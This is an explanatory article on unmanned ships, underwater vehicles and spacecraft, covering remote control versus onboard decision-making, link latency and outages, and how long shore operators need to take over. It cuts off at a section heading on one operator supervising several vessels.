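# Delegating high-level decisions to AI on unmanned vessels: remote control, onboard judgement and trust

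## Unmanned vessels and the decisions made on them

An unmanned vessel is a ship, submersible or spacecraft that travels with nobody aboard. The person responsible for it is usually in a control room far away, and can command it as long as a communication link carries pictures and measurements from the vessel and instructions back to it. These links fail for many reasons. On Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that inspects gas pipelines in the North Sea, seagulls nesting on the Starlink satellite antennas have occasionally disrupted the connection. Bjørg Mathisen Døving of the Reach Remote programme described the problem to Kongsberg Maritime, which supplied the vessel.

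Suppose that during one such gap the vessel's cameras show a small boat adrift, with people waving. Nobody ashore can see the images, and the inspection plan doesn't cover this situation. The vessel can continue along the pipeline, stop where it is, or turn towards the boat. On a crewed ship, the captain would choose. On this vessel, the software will do one of these things, even if it is only following an instruction an engineer wrote months earlier to hold position if the link drops.

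### Kinds of vessel and their present work

MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore*, a 2026 market review, separates unmanned surface vessels from maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). Unmanned surface vessels are smaller craft that people steer remotely or that run a programmed mission. MASS are larger ships with varying amounts of automation, and some still carry crews. The consultancy Intelatus counted 825 commercial designs and prototypes on offer from more than 300 suppliers, but that figure includes underwater vehicles and doesn't show how many vessels are in service. Most of the paid work is surveying seabeds, inspecting pipelines and cables, and monitoring wind farms. Ocean-crossing cargo ships with nobody aboard remain a longer-term prospect.

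Reach Remote 1 is among the most advanced working unmanned vessels. Its Norwegian operator, Reach Subsea, announced in *Reach Remote 1* (2025) that it had a permit to run the vessel entirely by remote control, without a support ship alongside. In February 2026 the vessel received its full Norwegian trading certificate, and Reach Subsea won a contract to inspect pipelines for the gas network operator Gassco (Reach Subsea, 2026). MarineLink reported that the pipelines to be inspected total about 3,500 kilometres. A conventionally crewed ship will do part of the work where the job requires it. By May 2026 the first two vessels of this type were sailing in the North Sea and Australian waters, according to Fenstad's *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (2026).

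Cargo vessels have moved more slowly towards unmanned operation. Marit is an all-electric ferry that carries groceries across the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten. MarineLink's *ASKO's Electric Self-driving Vessels Christened* (2022) described equipment for completely unmanned voyages and a plan to begin with a limited crew. In mid-2026, according to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Marit was still awaiting final approval and had two people aboard who could take control.

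The two trades also have different reasons for wanting a ship that makes its own decisions. A survey vessel with no cabins can replace a far larger ship, so its owner saves a great deal even if people ashore steer it the whole time. A cargo ship still has to be large enough to carry its cargo, whoever steers it. Håvard Nordahl of SINTEF, interviewed by Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, concludes that cargo ships must become more independent so that one crew can look after several. Moving each ship's whole bridge crew ashore would benefit the owner much less.

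According to *Nå kommer robotskipene* (Johnsen, 2026), the US Navy also wants ten unmanned ships, each almost 55 metres long and able to carry 150 tonnes over thousands of kilometres.

Autonomous underwater vehicles work without a cable to a mother ship. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an operator cannot steer one like a survey boat, and the vehicle carries its instructions on board. These vehicles are in routine use. In 2018 the survey company Ocean Infinity ran up to six at once off Australia and covered nearly 6,800 kilometres of survey line in 19.8 working days. More recently, according to MarineLink's *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology*, the Norwegian Offshore Directorate put a new HUGIN vehicle to work in June, and the contractor Saipem took its FlatFish through fully autonomous inspections of pipelines and structures in acceptance tests with the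 oil company Petrobras.

Spacecraft are the extreme case. A radio command takes minutes to reach Mars, more than twenty when the planets are far apart, so a craft that has to land or avoid a hazard in the meantime must act alone.

### Remote control, remote supervision and onboard judgement

Under remote control, a person at a distance gives the steering, speed or manoeuvring commands in real time. That person usually sits in a remote operations centre. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines such a centre in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026 and not yet mandatory, as a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. For Reach Remote 1, Kongsberg named a centre at Horten, on the Oslofjord.

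Under remote supervision, the vessel acts by itself while a person at a distance watches and can step in. Two survey vessels that the offshore contractor DEME has ordered for 2027 will use software to follow a planned route and avoid collisions, with operators ashore who can intervene, according to IO+'s *Unmanned ships will be performing more and more work at sea* (2026). How closely people supervise varies. At a centre in Singapore, qualified master mariners keep a continuous watch over the OMS Group's survey craft, as MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* reports. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, describes several coastal surveillance vessels working at once under one control centre, and Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, expects the whole industry to move from one operator per vessel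 to one operator for many. Both write for companies in this business, Ocean Infinity and Fugro, so their articles are better evidence of where the industry is heading than of how well one person can watch a fleet.

The remaining possibility is onboard judgement, in which the vessel's own software makes the decision and acts on it without waiting for anyone. Every unmanned vessel requires some onboard judgement, because even a ship that people steer by hand from shore needs some ability to act when the connection fails.

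### Why one label does not fit a whole ship

In a review of its treaties that ended in 2021 and 2022, IMO sorted ships by four degrees of autonomy, and writers on the subject have used them ever since. The wording in IMO's *Autonomous shipping* comes to this:

1. A ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers aboard operate it, and some functions may run unsupervised at times.
2. A remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard, who can take control.
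3. A remotely controlled ship without seafarers aboard.
4. A fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

Reach Remote 1 fits degree three fairly well. Yet when the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, Britain's shipping regulator, accepted the vessel's Norwegian certification, it described the ship as "fully autonomous", IMO's phrase for degree four (*UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations*, 2026). A reader of that post alone could suppose that software decides where the ship goes, but the permit of October 2025 was for remote operation. Kongsberg planned to add autonomous functions gradually, which makes the ship harder to label because it would move from one description towards the other one function at a time.

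When IMO drew up its degrees of autonomy in 2018, it called them non-hierarchical and noted that a ship might operate at more than one of them in a single voyage. In a chapter of Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of SINTEF Ocean explained that this is because a ship may run almost entirely by itself on the open sea in calm weather but may need a person at the controls in narrow, crowded waters.

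Authority can also differ between functions on the same ship at the same time. Many ordinary ships already sail with an empty engine room for part of the day while officers on the bridge monitor it. Krogness reports three ships that have no chief engineer aboard because one engineer ashore oversees all three; the plan is to move the navigator ashore next, then the captain. None of the four degrees describes a ship with its engineer in an office and its captain on the bridge. Rødseth proposed replacing the single label with three descriptions: how complex the operation is, how much the automation can do, and where the responsible people are and how quickly they can act. IMO has since taken a similar approach in the MASS Code, which applies to individual functions even when people aboard handle the rest. The ship's certificate comes with a summary of who or what performs each task.

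If authority can move during a voyage, someone has to decide in advance when it moves. The usual way is to define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a given autonomous or remote function is designed to work. For a collision-avoidance system, these might be open water, good visibility and a limit on the number of ships within a certain distance. The domain also covers the ship's condition, including the equipment failures that the designers expect the system to cope with.

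Near the edge of the domain, control may pass to a person in two ways. In a handover, the automation prompts a person to take control. A Norwegian trial of fleet supervision in the Oslofjord used this arrangement. Operators ashore normally see only the most important information about each ship, but when a ship runs into difficulty, an alert sounds and the screens switch to a full view of it. In a takeover, the person decides to take control without a prompt, perhaps after noticing something the software failed to detect.

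If nobody takes control in time, the vessel enters a fallback state, defined beforehand for when it leaves its design conditions or loses a function it needs. Rødseth, following guidelines from the classification society DNV GL (now DNV), distinguishes two kinds. In the milder kind, some systems keep running and the ship may recover. The other is a last resort, such as dropping anchor or shutting down the engines, and should be sustainable until help arrives. He avoids calling either kind safe, because nobody can define a state in which a ship is completely safe from every outside force. A vessel that stops in a shipping lane also obstructs other ships.

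### Four layers of decision

A list of functions shows who controls the engines and who controls the rudder, but it does not separate small decisions from serious ones, since a captain uses the rudder for both. Sorting decisions into four layers helps make that distinction.

**Steering and speed.** The clearest example is holding a course across a current, which autopilots have long done. They are given the course, and anyone can measure whether the ship is following it.

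**Manoeuvres around other traffic.** A ship might, for example, alter course to pass behind a ferry. The aim is still fairly clear, and the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, set out which vessel should give way in common encounters. The vessels DEME has ordered are meant to make these manoeuvres themselves.

**Changes to the voyage.** A ship may divert around a storm, turn back, or enter a port of refuge, a harbour where a damaged or endangered ship can shelter. The decision-maker has to weigh delay and cost against danger. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a systematic review of research on people who work with unmanned vehicles, cites differing expectations about who will make these decisions. The European project MUNIN foresaw automatic systems adjusting a ship's route for weather. In other work, operators ashore judge how serious a fault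 is and whether the ship should leave its route for repairs.

**Command decisions** determine what the vessel is for at a given moment, including whether to abandon the mission, go to a rescue or, on a warship, open fire. In a 2026 trial, the defence company BAE Systems fitted a 14-metre fast boat with software that could navigate, pursue a simulated threat and aim a gun, but an operator had to identify the target as a threat and authorise the shot. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Naval Today, 2026) reports BAE's claim that the system hit from about a kilometre, whereas a former Royal Marine firing the same weapon manually had to close to about 500 metres for comparable results. These are the manufacturer's figures for its own product, and they measure only aiming. BAE also required a human decision quite late, since in another part of the trial the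 software picked out the simulated threat and gave chase by itself, which is already a choice about the mission.

High-level decisions include changes to the voyage, command decisions, and any choice about the safety of others or about when to depart from a rule. A normally routine manoeuvre becomes a high-level decision when it involves such a choice. When two ships' courses cross, for example, the COLREGs require the ship that has the other on its right to give way, and the other should keep its course and speed. If an unmanned ship is keeping its course and the other vessel fails to turn, the rules permit the unmanned ship to act, and eventually require it to. It would ordinarily turn right, but suppose a fishing boat lies close on that side. The COLREGs allow a departure from their own text where immediate danger makes it necessary, and they leave the judgement of when and how to good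 seamanship. They do not give a programmer a figure for how much risk to put on the fishing boat in order to avoid the larger ship. The rudder command is the same as in any other turn, and the time available may be a minute or two.

Current commercial practice roughly follows these layers. According to MarineLink's market review, software may do the navigating, but mission planning and handling exceptions still rely heavily on people. This division depends on a person being available when an exception arises, with a working link and enough time to understand the situation. For cases where any of these is missing, the designer has to decide which decisions should still wait for a person, and what would justify not waiting. In the example of the drifting boat, waiting could harm the people aboard. Acting at once could also harm them, because software that misjudged the boat's drift could run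 it down on the way to help before anyone ashore had a chance to intervene.

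## What the communication link allows

For a person ashore to decide what to do about the drifting boat, the link must send back a usable picture and deliver an instruction in time to help. Four different faults can prevent this, and people often call all of them "delay".

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive. Engineers usually quote it for the round trip, since an operator has to send a command and then see its effect. Latency is most harmful to steering and other work that needs constant correction.

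Low bandwidth means the link carries too little data per second. Commands still get through because they are short, but video breaks up. That makes it harder to judge anything that requires a close look, such as whether people in a boat are in distress or only greeting the ship.

An outage is a period when no data arrives. If it lasts, it becomes a lost link, meaning that the vessel and operator cannot exchange usable information or commands. Nobody ashore can then make even simple decisions for the vessel.

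Radio interference from noise or deliberate jamming usually shows up as one of the faults above, because damaged messages arrive late or never. False data is harder to notice, because a forged command or a wrong position looks like a valid one. It can therefore spoil any decision, including those the vessel's own software makes.

### How long a message takes

Many ships use geostationary satellites, which stay 35,786 kilometres above one point on the equator. A command and its reply together cross that distance four times, which takes almost half a second at the speed of light. Starlink's satellites orbit at roughly 550 kilometres, so the same four crossings take less than a hundredth of a second.

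Hegarty, Omerdic and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Comparison of GEO and LEO Satellite Communication Systems*, tested a geostationary satellite link and Starlink from a research ship off Cork one afternoon in December 2022. The round trip took 627 milliseconds by geostationary satellite and 91 by Starlink, though they had to relay the Starlink connection through a mobile phone, which may have slowed it. Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025), in *FjordLink*, measured a median round trip of 46 milliseconds for Starlink on a moving vessel in the Kiel Fjord, with 99% of round trips under about 82. The two 5G networks they tested had slightly lower medians, but the slowest 1% of round trips took at least 450 milliseconds on one network and 1,376 on the other. Mobile coverage weakened as the vessel moved away from the masts ashore.

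Underwater vehicles are out of reach of radio, so they communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. A message takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 kilometres, and the sender waits more than 13 seconds for a reply. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the sender waits roughly 6 to 44 minutes for a reply.

An operator experiences more delay than these figures show. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study of remotely operated robots, models the delay as the sum of the command's journey, the computer processing, the machine's response and the return of the video. The vessel's internal network can add delay too. Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan (2026) measured connections on two cruise ships in *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships*. On one ship, the satellite part of the connection took about 21 milliseconds, but a computer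 on the passenger Wi-Fi waited more than 110 milliseconds for one reply in twenty.

### Why delay makes hand steering unstable

Suppose an operator sees the bow pointing left of the course and steers right. The picture is delayed, so it still shows the error after the vessel has begun to turn, and the operator keeps steering right. By the time the screen shows the bow on course, the vessel has swung past it, and commands still on their way will push it further. For the same reason, the operator then steers left for too long. With enough delay, each swing is larger than the one before.

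A simple equation shows how much delay is enough. Let e be the heading error, τ the total delay, and T the time in which the operator's correction would remove the error if it continued at the same rate. The operator reacts to the error as it was τ seconds ago, so the error changes at the rate

de/dt = −e(t − τ) / T

If the delay τ is less than about 0.37 T, where T is the time over which the operator tries to correct an error, the error dies away smoothly. Between 0.37 T and 1.57 T, the vessel swings from side to side but settles. Beyond that, the swings grow. An operator who tries to correct a responsive boat within one second therefore starts to overshoot at a delay of about 0.4 seconds and loses control at about 1.6 seconds. An operator who corrects a ship's heading over 20 seconds starts to overshoot at a delay of about 7 seconds. A real vessel tolerates less delay than the equation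 predicts, because its hull keeps turning for a while after the rudder returns to the centre.

Experiments on other machines fit this pattern. *Act-and-Wait Strategy for Mitigating the Effect of Latency in Remote Driving* (Ji, van den Boom and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car whose automatic steering coped with half a second of delay but became unstable at one second. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people used a joystick to steer a simulated robot along a route. Their speed and accuracy first fell significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. They slowed down partly on purpose, because a slower robot needs less frequent correction. According to *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), instability may begin at around 100 milliseconds.

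The test closest to work at sea used an underwater robot in a towing tank. In *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delays and Bandwidth Restrictions on Remote Operations* (Bauer, Klein and colleagues, 2025), an experienced pilot moved the robot around a target while the researchers degraded the communication link. The pilot could still control the robot with a delay of 100 milliseconds, but had only rough control at 500 milliseconds and hardly any above one second. The researchers call these results preliminary and subjective. They shouldn't be read as limits for a ship, which responds much more slowly.

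People learn to work around the delay without instruction. When Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between operators and a mechanical arm, most of them began to move the arm, stop, and wait to see the result. This works because no commands are still in transit when the operator judges the picture. Ji and colleagues made their simulated car stable again in a similar way, by switching the steering correction on and off at intervals.

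With the move-and-wait method, ten movements over the 10-kilometre acoustic link would involve more than two minutes of waiting. Wind and current also move a vessel during every pause, unlike a mechanical arm, which stays where the operator leaves it. The method therefore works best at sea if something on board holds the vessel steady. According to *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (2019), Ferrell and his colleague Sheridan went on to develop supervisory control, in which the machine makes the individual movements and a person oversees it. Remote supervision of ships divides the work in the same way.

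### Setting the delay against the vessel

The table shows how far three vessels travel during delays and gaps of different lengths. The example speeds are 15 knots for a cargo ship, 40 knots for a fast boat, and 0.2 metres a second for a vessel approaching a quay.

| Delay or gap | Cargo ship | Fast boat | Docking vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, median round trip, 0.046 s (Denizer and colleagues) | 0.4 m | 0.9 m | 1 cm |
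| Geostationary round trip, 0.63 s (Hegarty and colleagues) | 5 m | 13 m | 13 cm |
| Slow 5G round trip, 1.4 s (Denizer and colleagues) | 11 m | 29 m | 28 cm |
| Outage of 6 seconds | 46 m | 123 m | 1.2 m |
| Outage of 1 minute | 463 m | 1.2 km | 12 m |

Five metres matters little for a large cargo ship in open water. Yim and Park (2021), in *Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship's Collision*, simulated a 172-metre ship with a turning radius of 574 to 1,211 metres, depending on the rudder angle. They estimated how long the ship could delay a turn before the turn itself led to a collision. Of their four scenarios, the one with the least time to spare allowed an average of 7 to 31 seconds, depending on speed, and the one with the most allowed 2 to 13 minutes. A geostationary delay is less than a tenth of even the shortest of these times, but noticing the danger and choosing a response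 must also fit within them.

A fast boat turns within seconds, and 13 metres can be the whole gap between it and a floating log. A docking vessel moves only centimetres during the delay, but its clearances are also small, and whoever is steering has to keep correcting for wind and current. Remote control in such work is possible with a good link. Engineers in San Diego manoeuvred an 80-metre ship 8,000 kilometres away for four hours, and Wärtsilä's *Wartsila remote controls an 80 m ship from 8000 km away* describes the connection as having "no significant latency". The company supplied the equipment, so the test demonstrates what its system can do under favourable conditions.

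Latency is usually tolerable for high-level decisions on surface vessels. A 0.6-second delay won't change the choice of port or the route around a storm. Latency is also tolerable for some short-term commands. In Hegarty and colleagues' trial, the shore operator changed an underwater robot's heading by a few degrees and its depth by 10 centimetres at a time over both satellite links. The robot was holding its position automatically, and its software carried out each change. An instruction to divert to another port could work the same way. A person would choose the port and the vessel would steer itself there.

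None of these trials tested a rescue or a decision to abandon a mission, so the conclusion rests mainly on comparing the lengths of time involved. An exception is the crossing encounter with a fishing boat close on the right, where a second of delay could matter a great deal because the operator may have to decide at the last moment and then steer by hand.

### What the operator can see

Poor information is a more common obstacle to high-level decisions. Bauer and colleagues found that their underwater robot needed about 15 megabits per second. Below that, commands still got through but the video broke down, so the pilot could no longer steer. Capacity from vessel to shore matters most because the video travels in that direction. Hegarty and colleagues measured 1.7 megabits per second from vessel to shore by geostationary satellite and 13 by Starlink, so neither connection would have fully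 met the robot's needs.

Newer equipment is faster. Denizer and colleagues set a target of 50 megabits per second, enough for several high-definition cameras. Starlink averaged about 36 from the moving vessel, and the rate varied widely. They concluded that Starlink needs video software that lowers picture quality when capacity falls. This keeps the video of the view ahead running, but a small boat in the distance may appear as a few blurred squares.

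A person ashore can often make a high-level decision from a still photograph rather than video. Even at 1.7 megabits per second, a two-megabyte image arrives in about ten seconds, an acceptable delay for seeing clearly whether someone needs rescue. However, the vessel's software has to select which picture to send. If it hasn't flagged a boat as important, the person ashore may never receive the image that would have led them to consider a rescue.

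A 2018 survey of communication technology suggested that a more autonomous vessel needs less contact with shore. Zghyer, Ostnes and Halse, in *Is Full-autonomy the Way to Go Towards Maximizing the Ocean Potentials?* (2019), object that a person who supervises such a vessel still needs enough data to monitor it and to intervene. Both can be right at different times. A vessel that steers itself may send very little data for days, then need to send a great deal within a minute when something happens that its designers left to human judgement.

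More bandwidth does not correct false data. Zghyer and colleagues recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its satellite positioning failed and its autopilot followed the faulty positions. The crew aboard believed that all was well throughout. People watching the same positions on a screen ashore would have had even fewer ways to notice the error, and an onboard decision-maker relying on those positions would have made the same mistake.

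Forged commands are a separate danger. Bauer and colleagues describe MAVLink, a widely used message format for controlling unmanned vehicles. Its basic protection is a running count of messages and a checksum, a number calculated from each message and used to detect accidental damage. But an attacker can calculate a correct checksum for a false command. The newer version of MAVLink can add a cryptographic signature that proves who sent the message, but the signature is optional.

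### Outages and their pattern

Zhao and colleagues recorded 364 Starlink outages in 131.7 hours on the cruise ship *Silver Muse* and 44 in 83.5 hours on a second ship. Most lasted about a second or less. Obstructions caused 84 of the outages on *Silver Muse*, mostly while the ship was in Dubrovnik next to a bridge that probably blocked the antenna's view of the sky. One outage there lasted about six seconds, until the next scheduled change of satellite. Each ship had several antennas, so an outage on one did not necessarily interrupt every user.

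Availability, the share of time for which a link works, does not show these differences. Hegarty and colleagues' geostationary link failed once during their day-long trial, for about 52 seconds, or 0.06% of the time. If the *Silver Muse* outages averaged one second, they took up 0.08% of the voyage. These figures are almost the same, but hundreds of scattered one-second gaps barely affect a decision about the voyage, while a 52-second gap could last longer than the time available in a close encounter.

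Longer failures have already stopped unmanned vessels. *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026), a Reuters report based on internal US Navy documents, describes tests of unmanned boats and flying drones in California in April 2025, when Starlink struggled with the volume of data needed to control several vehicles at once. In its safety report, the Navy also criticised radios and a network system from two other suppliers. In August, a global Starlink outage left about two dozen unmanned boats adrift off the Californian coast and halted operations for almost an hour. In the preceding weeks, connections had dropped intermittently during a separate series of tests, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

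Reuters based its account on the documents and one person familiar with the matter; the Navy and SpaceX did not respond to the agency. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of cheap coverage almost everywhere outweigh the risk. Buying the service may be a sound decision, but the boats' designers still have to decide what the boats should do during an hour without a connection. A cargo ship that carried on at 15 knots would cover about 28 kilometres in that time.

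### What 99.9% availability means for a fleet

A communication link that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 0.001 × 8,760 = 8.8 hours a year. A ship that is under way for 6,000 hours a year and urgently needs help from shore once per 100 hours would need it 60 times a year. If outages are independent of those needs, the ship would have no link when it needs help 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 times a year on average, or about once in 17 years. In a fleet of 100 such ships, this would happen about 6 times a year.

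Those results assume that outages and emergencies are independent, but several things can make them occur together. A storm may disturb the antenna while it endangers the ship. Harbour structures block the sky where there is least room to manoeuvre. When several vessels need detailed attention at once, their video can overload the link, much as in the Navy's April tests. If an outage is ten times as likely when a ship needs help, each ship will be without its link at such a moment 0.6 times a year, and the fleet 60 times.

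A shared network can also cut off many ships at once. At any moment about 68 of the 100 ships are under way. If their links failed independently, usually all 68 would be in contact. If they all use the same satellite network and its 8.8 hours of failure a year come in a single event, all 68 lose contact, and about six will need urgent help before it returns. If the network instead failed once in ten years, for 88 hours, its availability and the yearly average of six cases would be the same, but the fleet would meet about 60 cases in one year and none in the other nine. A good record over several years is therefore weak evidence about the risk. An outage can also cause emergencies, because vessels that stop when they lose contact may drift towards rocks or other traffic.

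A second link helps to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the first. Two independent links, each with 99.9% availability, would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each link's outages come from a cause that disables both, such as a power failure on the vessel, that rises to about 53 minutes. Several Starlink antennas on one mast protect against a broken antenna, but they would all have lost service in the August 2025 outage.

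## What an operator ashore can do in the time available

Even a perfect link only brings the picture ashore. A person there still has to see it, make sense of it and respond while the vessel keeps moving. Suppose an unmanned cargo ship detects another ship on a collision course. For the operator to turn the ship away, these things have to happen in order:

1. The operator notices the problem, either from an alert or by watching the screens.
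2. Pictures and measurements of the situation arrive from the vessel.
3. The operator works out what is happening and what is likely to happen next.
4. The operator chooses a response.
5. The command reaches the vessel.
6. The vessel begins to respond.

The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which action can still avert harm. The intervention works only if

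t(notice) + t(data) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(respond) ≤ time budget

On a good satellite link, a command arrives in well under a second and a sharp photograph within about ten seconds, so the steps that depend on a person usually take longest. Software can also use up some of the available time before the operator learns of the problem. If the collision-avoidance system spends three minutes searching for a safe course before sending an alert, the operator has three minutes less to respond.

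An operator ashore often carries out a high-level decision by sending the software a new instruction rather than by moving the rudder. *A Mission Exchange Model (MEZ) for Autonomous Inland Waterway Navigation* (Hagaseth et al., 2025) describes how this could work on rivers and canals. Before departure, the operator sends the vessel a mission that includes the route, the timetable and the situations it should report. During the voyage, the navigation software sends requests ashore. The operator evaluates each one and then takes control, contacts a lock or bridge operator, or sends a changed mission. At any moment, only the operator or the software controls the vessel.

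### How long people need to understand a situation

Like an operator ashore, a captain called to the bridge by a junior officer must quickly find out what is wrong before taking over. The captain may have been asleep or busy elsewhere. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 master mariners, who are licensed to command a ship, how long they need to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions. Their answers averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest answers were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call.

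The captains also estimated that, on average, they had 10.3 minutes available in their latest emergency and took control after 3.2. For the most stressful call they could remember, the averages were 8.1 and 3.1 minutes, so they were hardly any faster when they had less time. Wróbel and colleagues think captains hurry to the bridge in either case and find out how urgent the problem is only when they get there. The estimates hardly varied with years of experience. The stressful calls were most often about collision avoidance, even though captains deal with it throughout their careers. The researchers suspect that junior officers may have called too late.

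These figures are the recollections of a small group of volunteers, ten of whom left some questions unanswered. They also appear to include the walk to the bridge, although the paper is inconsistent about this, and an operator already at a console would save that time. But a captain aboard knows the ship, can feel the weather and hears an explanation from a colleague. That explanation seems to matter a great deal. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's briefing effective, while only 18 found the bridge alarms and automatic messages effective and 11 called them ineffective. An operator taking over an unmanned vessel would have only the automatic messages at first.

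Wróbel and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that a person already in the control room needs around 20 seconds or more to take over. That may be long enough to take the controls and make an obvious turn, but judging a doubtful situation, as high-level decisions often require, could take much longer.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested people under similar time pressure in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. In a simulator, 32 navigators and video gamers watched vessels for 5 or 30 minutes and then had to intervene twice. The automation detected the first critical event and handed over control, but participants had to detect the second themselves. Each participant supervised either one vessel or three and had either 20 or 60 seconds to act. Only some had decision-support software.

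Participants performed worse with 20 seconds than with 60, with three vessels than with one, and without decision support. Both navigators and gamers had useful skills, but neither group outperformed the other. The experiment had 32 participants and varied five factors with two settings each, which makes 32 possible combinations. It can therefore show the average effect of going from one vessel to three, but it gives little evidence about performance under several difficulties at once, such as three vessels, 20 seconds and no decision support.

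### A head-on encounter

Two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, so the distance between them shrinks at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. Suppose the software detects the other ship at 6 miles and alerts the operator immediately, and the turn has to begin before the ships are 2 miles apart. The operator has 8 minutes to act while the ships close the 4 miles in between.

An operator as quick as the average captain in the survey will understand the situation after 2.9 minutes, which leaves 5.1 minutes to choose a response and send the command. An operator as slow as the slowest captain will need 10 minutes, by which time the ships will be only a mile apart. The table repeats the calculation for other distances.

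| Distance at the alert | Time until the ships are 2 miles apart | Time left after 2.9 minutes (average captain) | Time left after 10 minutes (slowest captain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 miles | 20 min | 17.1 min | 10 min |
| 6 miles | 8 min | 5.1 min | 2 min too late |
| 4 miles | 4 min | 1.1 min | 6 min too late |
| 3 miles | 2 min | 0.9 min too late | 8 min too late |

A designer can also start from the time an operator needs. To give the operator t minutes, the software has to send the alert when the ships are 2 + t/2 miles apart. For the slowest captain that means 7 miles, which leaves no time for the decision itself. But many ships that seem to be on a collision course at 7 miles will change course long before they become a danger, so alerting earlier will give the operator more alerts that need no action. A small boat may also not show up on the sensors until it is much closer than 7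 miles.

Some encounters leave too little time for an operator who has not been following them. If a crossing ship fails to give way while a fishing boat lies close on the other side, the operator may have a minute or two, which is less than the average captain needed. In the tightest of Yim and Park's simulated encounters, a 20-second takeover would use most of the time available to begin the turn or exceed it, depending on the ship's speed. In crowded waters, then, either the operator must already be watching that vessel closely or the software must be able to decide.

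Decisions about the voyage allow the operator much more time. If a storm lies across tomorrow's route, the operator has hours, so even the slowest captain's 10 minutes make no difference. A rescue falls in between. The people in a drifting boat may be able to wait half an hour for a decision, but a cargo ship that sails on at 15 knots in the meantime will be 7.5 nautical miles away. If the ship slows down or stops nearby when it detects the boat, the operator's delay matters much less.

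How long the operator has therefore depends partly on what the vessel does while it waits. In Hagaseth and colleagues' scheme, a mission can include points where the vessel stops, notifies the operator and waits for an acknowledgement. It might stop before a lock while the operator radios the lock keeper, or before automatic mooring while the operator checks on camera that the berth is clear. The researchers tried parts of the scheme with a small unmanned craft in Trondheim. Planned stops suit canals, where the designer already knows the locations of the locks and berths. A seagoing ship could use them at a harbour entrance, but they wouldn't help in an unexpected encounter.

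### Noticing a problem after hours of watching

These calculations assume that the operator immediately notices the alert or the danger itself. People are not good at this when little happens. In a 1950 experiment, Mackworth asked people to watch a clock that occasionally skipped a second and to note each skip. Their performance fell sharply after about 30 minutes, according to Arholm (2019) in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*. Arholm also describes a 12-person maritime study by Pazouki and colleagues, who introduced an automation fault without an alarm. All but one of the participants who had received no specific training failed to recognise it.

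According to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch wrote in its July 2025 annual report that humans are poor monitors and find other things to do when they have too little stimulation. The report was about watchkeepers on crewed ships, but an operator ashore has even less stimulation, because the room does not move and the sea appears only on a screen.

Veitch and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Participants who watched for 30 minutes were more bored than those who watched for five, but performed only slightly worse. However, Mackworth's participants could keep up their performance for only about 30 minutes, and a working shift lasts for hours.

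*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on visits and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, mainly in Nordic ferry services. The ferries repeat the same route, with crossings of 10 to 30 minutes. Interviewees expected remote operators' minds to wander during quiet periods, even though they would have to be ready to act at any moment. Some navigators also feared that operators who rarely intervene would lose the skill to do it well.

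Ship's engineers told the researchers that they often hear or smell a fault before any alarm goes off. Ashore, they would have to rely on the alarms, which are not very reliable at present. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of failed battery sensors. On another, a power failure could set off hundreds of alarms at once. At one remote operations centre, each workstation had up to 13 screens, with displays and controls that worked in different ways, so an operator could notice a problem immediately but lose time identifying it.

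Touch signals might replace some of what operators lose by leaving the ship. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft for hazards. Participants rated their awareness higher with touch signals, with or without visual ones, than with visual signals alone, and rated their workload no higher. Because these were self-ratings and the study involved no ships, the result is a reason to try touch signals in a maritime control room, but it doesn't show that they speed up interventions there.

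Better alerts would still cover only the problems that designers had thought of. When Wróbel and colleagues asked captains why officers had called them to the bridge, nobody mentioned fire until the researchers asked about the most stressful call. A designer who had based the list of alerts on the captains' first answers would have left out fire.

### One operator for several vessels

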